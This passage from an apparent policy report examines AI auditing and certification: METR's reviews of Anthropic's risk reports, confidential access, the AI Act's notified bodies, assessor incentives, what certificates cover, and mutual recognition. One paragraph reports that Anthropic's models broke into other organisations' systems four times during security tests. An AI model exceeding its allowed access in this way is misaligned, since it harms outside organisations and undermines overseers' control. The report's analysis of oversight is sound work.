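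METR had much more access for its next review, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In its public report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97, or about two, from one of the company's indicators.

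METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the limit and how uncertain Anthropic was.

In an earlier review, of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and crude to provide much evidence about the risk. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

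A pass-or-fail certificate would have shown "pass" in all these cases and omitted the most useful findings, which were METR's doubts about the safeguards, the reporting of the speed-up and the survey. An audit result for a general-purpose model should therefore include the auditor's reasons and the evidence that would change the conclusion.

Outside scrutiny can also help a company discover its own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems on three occasions during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then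 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The company had missed the fourth incident by mistake rather than hidden it, and an AAL-2 audit is good at finding this kind of error.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker, and details of a training method could help a competitor. Auditors also become targets for thieves. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. They add that companies may fear leaks if they share an auditor with a rival.

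Cost also limits how deeply assessors can look. The paper roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing, but they could exceed what the maker of an X-ray tool earns from it, so most makers of specialised products will need something cheaper. Letting the assessor choose at random which test results to repeat costs very little and makes it harder for the maker to show only its best work.

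Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to adopt several of them:

- **Work on the premises.** Auditors use the company's offices and monitored computers, so documents never leave the building.
- **Clean teams.** Before a merger, a small group may see both companies' secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.
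- **Divided audits.** Each auditor examines one part of the company, and a leak exposes only that part.
- **Secure test environments.** The auditor can run tests without copying the model, and the company cannot see the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on chips with protected memory, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

METR's new arrangement with Anthropic is mostly of the first kind. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions.

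This protects Anthropic's secrets better than it protects METR's methods. A company that supplies the auditors' computers could in principle watch which files they open and which questions they ask, and then prepare for the next audit. A secure test environment would prevent this during tests of the model, but the company would still see the interviews and document reviews.

The first results under closer access also show how much evidence may be withheld from the public. METR could publish its main conclusions on the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.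 Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it. This matters particularly because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors can verify a claim only if it is clear what would make it true or false, and that AI companies do not yet make such claims about the risk of losing control of their models. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra thinks standards cannot develop while outsiders have to rely on judgements they cannot examine, and wants the evidence itself to be public.

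The methods for assessing misalignment still need criticism from many researchers, which is a strong argument against treating confidential audits as a substitute for publication. Financial auditors can work in private because accountants already agree on how to count money. Full publication would reveal real secrets, however, and companies would respond by writing less down or showing auditors less.

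At present the company decides what stays secret, although it benefits from leaving out evidence that is embarrassing as well as evidence that is dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the unredacted report at AAL-3, and nothing technical prevents a regulator from asking for the same at AAL-2. The regulator could then reject redactions that protect only the company's reputation. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds its records.

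## Who may certify, and who pays them

A financial auditor who draws an unfavourable conclusion may lose the client. Most assessors of AI systems face the same problem, because the company they assess usually chooses and pays them. Buyers need to know that an assessor can find faults and will report them. Accreditation deals mainly with the ability to find faults. It includes rules on impartiality, but does little to change who pays the assessor.

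### Competence standards for assessors

Accreditation bodies judge assessors against the ISO/IEC 17000 series. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, list the four standards that matter most for the Act. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in a personal capacity.

| Standard | Who follows it | Possible work on the X-ray tool |
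|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measuring how many collapsed lungs the tool finds |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Judging the test results and documents, then certifying the tool |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how the company runs its work |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining the tool and giving a professional judgement |

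ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results and compare its work with that of other laboratories. If the laboratory declares a pass or a fail, it must also document its "decision rule", meaning how it accounts for uncertainty. This partly fills a gap in ISO's draft on robustness, which has no rule for sampling error. Two accredited laboratories could still reach opposite verdicts on a tool with a measured drop of 4 points and a confidence interval extending to 5.6, but each would have to disclose the rule it used.

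The two standards for certifiers focus more on independence. The person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the assessment. A product certifier may not act as a consultant on the products it certifies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 goes further and bars certifiers from offering any consultancy on management systems. A certifier that has carried out a company's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying that company's system.

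An accreditation body checks an assessor by reading its procedures, interviewing its staff and watching them work with a client. It then accredits the assessor for a defined scope, so a laboratory's accreditation for thermometers is not evidence that it can test neural networks. The accreditation body also needs people who can recognise a poor AI test, and they are as scarce as good testers.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ISO and IEC intend it to make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates comparable and to give accreditation bodies a common basis for judging auditors' competence. Some certifiers had already issued certificates by the time it was published, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor who meets ISO/IEC 42006 knows how to examine a company's handling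 of AI risks but may never have tested a model.

The choice of accreditation standard affects what kind of expert carries out the assessment. For the AI Act's own notified-body procedure, European accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, because the work includes assessing the technical documentation as well as auditing the quality system. For some procedures in other product laws, they prefer ISO/IEC 17021-1, with an added requirement that auditors know the product. These preferences are not binding, and a member state could choose differently.

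Jacobs and colleagues also found that several of those other procedures do not include an audit of the maker's quality system, although such an audit is central to the AI Act's own approach. The July 2026 amendments, made after they finished their article, seem to close this gap. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, assessment and later surveillance of the quality system now also apply to high-risk AI in products.

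### From accreditation to designation

Even an accredited assessor cannot act as a notified body until a national authority has verified that it meets the legal requirements and notified the European Commission and the other member states, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, does this for radio equipment, and other authorities do it for other products.

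AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design or market high-risk AI, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their work. The body needs liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. It can subcontract, but it must always have enough staff of its own who understand the relevant types of AI and data, partly to judge the subcontractors' work.

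Article 31 does not stop a provider from choosing and paying its notified body. The amendments make an unusual exception for systems whose outside assessment is the responsibility of the European AI Office. The Commission assigns that work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment at once if it performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but it cannot promise the body more work in return for a pass.

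Each designation covers only certain codes. For the X-ray tool, the notified body would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images. Separate codes cover three kinds of biometric system, generative AI and "emerging" technologies, which include AI agents. The codes should stop a body that knows only text software from assessing medical images, if the authorities check each code seriously.

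### How many notified bodies there are

For most of 2026, probably no bodies, or almost none, were designated for the AI Act. *The orphan line item*, a blog post, reports that NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, listed none, but also that "very few" had been fully designated by March. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected in 2026 that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, because they depend on EU and national rules that were not yet in place.

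Some assessors have begun to prepare. DEKRA, a German testing company, says that the Dutch accreditation council has accredited it for biometric AI systems and that it is the first to have this status under the Act. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but DEKRA cannot issue certificates under the Act until a member state also designates it.

Governments caused much of the delay. The Act's rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025, yet Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is dated 22 July 2026. In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025). Its members would profit from more assessment work, but they also know how slow designation can be. Under the EU's current medical device law, assessors could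 apply from November 2017. The first was designated about 14 months later, in January 2019, and only about 20 bodies were ready when the law took full effect in May 2021. At the same pace, applications made in February 2027 would lead to a first AI designation in April 2028, four months before the duties for medical devices begin.

The amendments let an assessor that works in several product sectors apply only once. They also let existing notified bodies for products assess high-risk AI for the time being, if an authority has already checked their independence, competence and staffing. These bodies must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028.

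This temporary arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the staffing requirement includes knowledge of AI, which an older designation for medical devices may not have covered. Second, the preamble says the temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end six months before the duties for medical devices start. The article itself sets only a deadline for applications. If authorities follow the preamble, a body whose application is still pending in February 2028 would have to stop using the power. The Commission plans guidelines on the competences and designation of assessors, according to IPEX, a website where EU parliaments share documents. Those guidelines should settle when the power ends.

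Biometric systems have no such transitional arrangement, although the duties for them start earlier, in December 2027. If the standards needed for self-assessment and the assessors are both late, a provider could have no lawful way to put a new system on the market.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, has had a similar problem. Its rules on notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026, but no body had been designated by 8 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide.

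A shortage also changes assessors' incentives. A notified body with a two-year waiting list does not need to please any single client, so it can be strict. But it earns more by assessing clients quickly, and an authority will hesitate to close it down.

### Other ways to find assessors

Singapore is trying to build a supply of testers, although no law requires anyone to hire them. On 18 May 2026 its digital minister announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, run by the AI Verify Foundation. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the foundation saw two obstacles: few firms could do technical testing, and nobody had clearly defined what made a firm qualified.

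According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation plans to compare the testing services these firms claim to offer with guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for testing applications based on language models. It will also review each firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The programme was due to open in the third quarter of 2026, and six firms or groups, including PwC and Resaro, had shown interest by the time it was announced, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*.

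Free accreditation keeps the scheme open to small firms and means that the foundation does not depend on fees from the firms it judges. The published criteria cover a firm's skills and finances but not its independence from clients. Accreditation therefore cannot prove that a tester is independent, although a representative of Asenion, one of the interested firms, said it would let testers do so. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it would help promote the same firms it has to discipline. It clearly states that accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe.

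Britain has focused on developing the AI assurance profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which it values at about £1 billion in 2024. Those figures overstate the supply of independent assessors, because third-party firms make up only a small part of the market. The government planned to bring experts together to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying individual professionals. It also planned to spend £11 million on new assurance methods. It considered accrediting firms premature while standards were still missing.

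That caution has some support from other industries. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the CDEI, a British government centre for data ethics, draws on interviews with experts in fields from nuclear safety to medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. Certifying individual testers also has a limit, since a skilled tester can still work for a firm that wants to keep its clients happy. The roadmap's plans are less certain now because the government that published it left office in 2026.

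BSI, Britain's national standards body, is also a commercial certifier. Singal reported that BSI's October 2026 schemes cover high-risk biometrics, product risk management and the performance of language models. Companies can already buy these certificates, and BSI has long experience of assessing products. But BSI helps to write standards, designs schemes and sells certificates, so it has a commercial interest in requirements that many customers can meet. A voluntary certificate for a biometric system also does not replace an assessment by a notified body where the AI Act requires one.

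In the United States, several proposals would have the government license private verifiers. Hadfield and Clark set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, the government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires AI companies to buy services from one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers certified by such a body some protection against lawsuits. Two bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, also rely on independent verification organisations.

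Licensed verifiers could hire experts at salaries that few governments pay, but they might compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences, which works if failures are frequent enough to count. If a careless verifier doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 500, its record will almost certainly show no catastrophe for decades. For such risks, the government has to examine the verifier's work directly, so it still needs some experts of its own.

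### What happens when the client chooses and pays

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire and pay an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed the following for two years:

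- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was above the usual market price.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

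Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly on plants in the reformed group, so the old system's problem was not mainly a shortage of skilled or honest auditors. Plants in the reformed group then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

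The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or higher fees. The auditors were also measuring something an engineer could measure again. The findings therefore apply well to the X-ray tool, because a second laboratory can count the cases it missed. They are a weaker guide to audits of whether an advanced model might pursue its own goals, because nobody has a reliable measurement to check the auditor's verdict against.

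Lax certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) checked websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for spam and harmful downloads. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site people already trust, and TRUSTe did little to keep dubious sites out. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, which was stricter, did not show the same pattern.

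The comparison is imperfect, since a site could honour its privacy policy and still send spam, and it does not show that the seal made any site worse. It is still a warning for voluntary AI schemes, because the makers with the weakest products may be the keenest to buy an easy certificate.

An assessor can follow its procedures and still miss a fraud, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's founder later admitted that staff hid the evidence before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or looked at the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little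 medical silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that the law aimed to protect patients but left it to national law whether they could claim compensation. Schmitt lost in Germany, but a Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

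EU legislators responded by requiring notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. That rule applies to the maker of the X-ray tool. The AI Act requires a notified body to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's, and to carry out periodic audits, but the audits do not have to be unannounced. A provider of face recognition software could therefore prepare for every visit, as PIP did.

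### Remedies and what they cost

If assessors are assigned at random, they no longer lose business by failing a product. But random assignment also matches assessors to products less well, especially if only a few assessors know the technology. A developer may also have good reasons to refuse an assessor that works for a rival. An authority could draw at random from a list of qualified assessors and let the developer reject one without giving reasons. This would keep most of the benefit, though developers would probably reject the strictest assessor.

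**Pooled fees** go further. Companies pay into a fund that pays the assessors, so no assessor receives money from the company it assesses. Someone then has to set the price. If it is too low, assessors may save time by testing less, and if it is too high, makers of specialised products may give up. A fixed fee also gives assessors no reason to do more than the minimum, so Gujarat's auditors received a bonus for accuracy in the second year. METR instead relies on donations and declines payment for its evaluations, but few donors would pay for audits of hiring software.

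**Public spot checks** are probably the best value for products with measurable errors. An assessor that cares only about money will refuse to issue a false pass if

c × d × P > R,

where c is the share of certificates that the authority checks, d the chance that a check exposes a false pass, P the penalty and R what the assessor would lose by failing the client. Suppose that R is €60,000 in future fees and P is €2 million, because the assessor would lose its designation, and that d is 60%. The authority then needs to check just over 5% of certificates. If each check costs €15,000, that adds about €750 to the cost of a certificate.

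The result depends on a credible penalty. If an authority would actually withdraw a designation in only one case in ten, because no other assessor is available, it would have to check half of all certificates to have the same effect. The shortage of notified bodies therefore weakens the supervision of those that exist. But software is easier to recheck than smoke emissions, because assessors could store the exact version they tested, and the authority could run it years later on images that neither the maker nor the assessor has seen.

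**Liability** makes an assessor pay for the harm it fails to prevent, which would give injured patients like Schmitt some compensation. But it works slowly, and victims have to prove both that the assessor was negligent and that the negligence harmed them. A rejected job applicant would rarely know they had a claim. Insurers could act earlier by charging careless assessors more, but they have little data on AI losses to set premiums. Very strict liability might also drive small firms out of a market that already has too few assessors.

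Brundage and colleagues want an **auditor of auditors** for the most advanced AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created this non-profit body in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It inspects, and can ban, the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees. In its 2023 inspections, 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The board deliberately picks many audits because they are risky, so the figure does not represent the whole profession, but it shows that trained auditors with agreed standards can still do a lot of poor work. The board's budget was about $400 million in 2025, far more than the young market for AI audits could pay.

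Accreditation bodies already supervise assessors, and EU law allows only one accreditation body per country so that these bodies don't compete for customers by being lenient. But they mostly examine assessors' competence and procedures, and TÜV Rheinland's procedures looked sound while PIP, a breast implant maker it assessed, was hiding its use of unapproved silicone. A new oversight body would add the most if it repeated some of the assessors' tests and published the results, naming each assessor.

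For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies and use standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. People who move between auditors and AI companies would have to observe a waiting period. These rules cost little and could start immediately. But the field is small, and many of the people who know how to examine an advanced model have recently worked for a company that builds one, so a long waiting period would shut out some of the best candidates.

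## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

Even a skilled and independent assessor can vouch only for what it examined, as it was at the time. The most common AI certificate covers how a company manages AI, which usually changes slowly. An AI product is harder to certify because its maker may change it every few weeks.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) lets an organisation decide which of its activities its AI management system covers and which risks are acceptable. The organisation then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or leaving out controls. A control is any measure that affects a risk, such as having a doctor review every reported error. The standard comes with a list of controls, but an organisation may omit some and add its own.

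NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces the rules for the two-stage audit. In stage 1, auditors study the company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records to check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. They must also confirm that the company has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for and has met its own objectives.

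At the hypothetical maker of X-ray software, auditors might pick ten reports of missed collapsed lungs and check whether staff investigated each one by the company's own deadline. They would not run the software on new images to count its misses, and they may not see the code or the raw data. Before the audit, the company must declare any confidential information it will not show, and the certifier decides whether the audit can be adequate without that information.

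The rules also state that such an audit is "not a legal compliance audit". Buyers in Europe could easily overlook this because CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. The adoption did not give ISO/IEC 42001 the legal effect of EN 18286.

### How to read the scope

*Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certifier ISOQAR, recommends that a certificate's scope name the company's role (such as developer or user of AI), its activities, their boundaries and the version of the statement of applicability. One sample scope covers only a hosted service that the managers of two teams use to check sales and marketing data. A company with that scope could truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even though the auditors never looked at the AI in its products.

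LL-C (2026), another certifier, issued the Danish company Auditdata a certificate that covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and the improvement of products, as well as consulting and internal processes. This wording describes AI mainly as a tool for the company's own work, so a customer would have to ask whether the certificate also covers AI features inside a product.

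Auditdata's certificate also states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) requires this statement. A certified company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging either.

Suprema, a South Korean maker of fingerprint and face readers for doors, has a certificate that covers the AI in its products. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) notes that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI rather than how well a product performs. Suprema's chief executive said customers need to know that the AI is accurate as well as responsibly governed, but the certificate is evidence only of good governance.

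Suppose two certified makers sell door readers. One maker's reader lets in a stranger once in 10,000 attempts, and the other's once in a million. If strangers try each door 2,000 times a month, the first reader will admit one about every five months and the second about every 42 years. Both makers could pass the same audit, as long as each measures its errors and responds as its own procedures require.

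Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had been certified. The company has since released several generations of models. These releases do not end the certification, because it covers the management system and not any particular model. A three-year cycle from the announcement would run until January 2028.

### What a product certificate has to identify

In product certification, "specific AI systems themselves become the object of conformity assessment", according to a proposal form on the website of BIS, India's national standards body. The assessor first has to establish what the system consists of. Take a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait:

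| Part | Possible change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | The chatbot interprets the same symptoms differently |
| Instructions, which the company adds to every conversation | The company asks for shorter answers | The chatbot leaves out a warning |
| Tools | The chatbot can now book appointments | A wrong answer leads directly to a wrong action |
| Data sources | Someone replaces a medical guideline | The chatbot gives different advice although its software is the same |

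If each of the chatbot's four parts has a 10% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others, the chance that all four are unchanged after six months is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. After a year it is below 1%. A certificate that gives only the chatbot's brand name would therefore soon refer to a different system.

For files that the company controls, the certificate can include a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This does not work for a model that runs on a supplier's computers, because the company cannot inspect the file and has to trust the supplier's version number. A data source that is supposed to stay current has to change, so the certificate could instead specify who may change it and what checks they must carry out.

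The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC guidance on certification schemes suggests that a product certificate give the system's unique identification, its intended users and uses, and any uses it is not meant for. A scheme should also identify the system's inputs and the stages of its life cycle that the assessment covers. A drafting note that begins "Not sure how to tackle this" leaves open how much a maker may change the system before it needs a new assessment.

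A newer ISO/IEC project, *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment* (26741), would set the minimum content for a description of the AI system being assessed, including its boundaries, intended purpose and operating context. Makers, customers and independent assessors could all use it. According to the proposal, existing descriptions differ so much in structure, terms and detail that it is hard to compare results between assessors or countries. Members' voting on the proposal closed on 16 July 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, so a finished standard is probably years away.

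A common description would let a buyer see that a certified chatbot used one model and the chatbot on sale uses another. The project would not determine whether that difference matters, because its scope excludes assessment procedures.

### Three ways to handle updates

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a notified body assessed the system, the provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Providers that assess their own systems make this judgement themselves, and they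 save money if they decide a change is not substantial. Even if the system doesn't change, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III uses and five years for regulated products.

The American FDA can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. This suits changes that a maker can describe precisely, such as retraining X-ray software on images from a new scanner. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider specified and documented them in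 the initial assessment.

Brundage and colleagues propose that **audit findings expire automatically** when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Each certificate would list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and define which changes require a review. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters like governance once or twice a year, and releases or serious incidents when they happen. Automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change daily. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger recertification.

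When there is doubt about a change, a certificate under the AI Act remains in force until someone concludes that the change is substantial. If findings instead expire automatically, the company cannot rely on them again until an auditor has checked the change. Automatic expiry is safer for users but could cause long gaps in certification.

### A certified chatbot gets a new model

Suppose the symptom chatbot has a product certificate, and that it recognised 485 of 500 emergencies (97%) in the certification test. The supplier then replaces the model, but the instructions, tools and data sources stay the same. The chatbot now recognises 490 of the same 500 (98%), including 12 it used to miss, but it misses 7 it used to recognise.

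The improvement is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of

√(12 + 7 − (12 − 7)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the new version could be slightly worse or clearly better. The table assumes that the chatbot counts as a medical device and as a high-risk system under the AI Act.

| Approach | What the company has to do | What happens to the approval |
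|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tell the notified body before the change if it could affect compliance | The notified body requires a new assessment, adds a supplement or leaves the certificate as it is |
| FDA plan | Run the tests in the plan, or apply again if the plan does not cover a new model | It continues if the plan covers the change and the chatbot passes |
| Expiring findings | Ask the auditor to review the new version | Findings on the chatbot's behaviour lapse at once, while findings on governance can stand |

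**Under the AI Act**, the notified body should look at the seven new misses even if the company argues that a higher score cannot harm compliance. If most of the misses are heart attacks in women, for example, the new model has made the chatbot more dangerous for women although its total score has improved.

Under an FDA-style plan, the company and the regulator could have agreed that a new model passes if the lower end of the interval is above −1 point. This one would pass. But if the company compares each new model only with the previous one, five replacements could each lose almost a point and together lose almost five. The plan should therefore compare every model with the version the regulator first approved. The FDA would also have good reason to reject a plan that covers any future model from the supplier, because a new model may fail in ways the agreed tests do not measure.

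**If findings expire** with each new model, timing becomes the main problem. The chatbot gets a new model every four months and a review takes three, so it would have valid findings for only one month in four. The company can avoid this if its contract lets it keep the old model until the review is complete, but not every supplier will accept that.

A combination would work better than any of the three alone. Findings about behaviour could lapse by default, but after a routine replacement, a test agreed in advance could renew them within days. The company would need a full reassessment only if the chatbot failed that test or its purpose changed.

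### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years, then a recertification audit before the certificate expires. In Auditdata's case, the certifier made its certification decision on 9 April 2026, the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027, and the certificate expires on 8 April 2029.

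Between audits, the company must report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in NABCB's checklist include changes in ownership, key staff, sites and scope, and major changes to the management system, but not a new AI model. The list is not exhaustive, but the maker of the symptom chatbot could probably replace the model without telling the certifier of its management system, whose auditors might not learn of the change until their next visit.

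If a company misses a surveillance audit, the certifier suspends the certificate. According to DQS, a certifier, the company may not use the certificate or the logo during that time. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* normally limits a suspension to six months for many schemes. The certifier then restores the certificate if the company has solved the problem, and otherwise usually withdraws it permanently. Companies normally have 21 days to appeal. After a withdrawal, they must stop advertising the certification.

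### How a buyer can check a certificate

A certificate can stop being valid before its printed expiry date. Some certifiers tried to issue one-year certificates, partly to reduce the risk that clients would misuse three-year ones. European Accreditation (2026), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, ruled in March that this is not allowed, because a certificate must show the end of the three-year cycle. The ruling follows the standard's wording, but one-year certificates would have protected buyers better, because a company whose certificate is suspended in 2027 may still have a copy with a 2029 expiry date.

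A buyer should therefore take four steps:

1. Read the scope and ask the seller for the statement of applicability it refers to.
2. Ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid. Certifiers must answer such requests, with rare exceptions for reasons such as security. Some also print a code on the certificate that buyers can check online, as LL-C did for Auditdata.
3. Check with the accreditation body that the certifier's accreditation covers this standard.
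4. For a product certificate, compare the version that the assessor examined with the version on sale, and ask what has changed.

Public registers can help, but some contain too little information. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), from an industry association, gives a listing date of 21 October 2025 for the company's ISO/IEC 42001 entry, but no scope or expiry date. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker showing each AI company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, which an oversight body would update after important changes. For products, the tracker should also list the exact version the auditor examined, so that buyers can find out about a new model without relying on the seller.

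## How mutual recognition works in established industries

The authority in an importing country can refuse an exporter's valid certificate. Since the 1990s, governments have signed mutual recognition agreements to prevent this. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130. Most cover telecoms equipment, electronics or inspections of medicine factories. Few governments report whether their agreements work, so much of the evidence comes from a handful of well-documented cases.

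### Four forms of recognition

An importing country can accept a little of another country's work or nearly all of it. The table starts with the weakest form.

| Form | What the importer accepts | What the exporter saves | What control the importer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | A foreign laboratory's measurements | Repeated tests | Running the tests in its own laboratories |
| Certificates | A foreign assessor's verdict that a product meets the importer's rules | Repeated tests and reviews | The verdict on each product |
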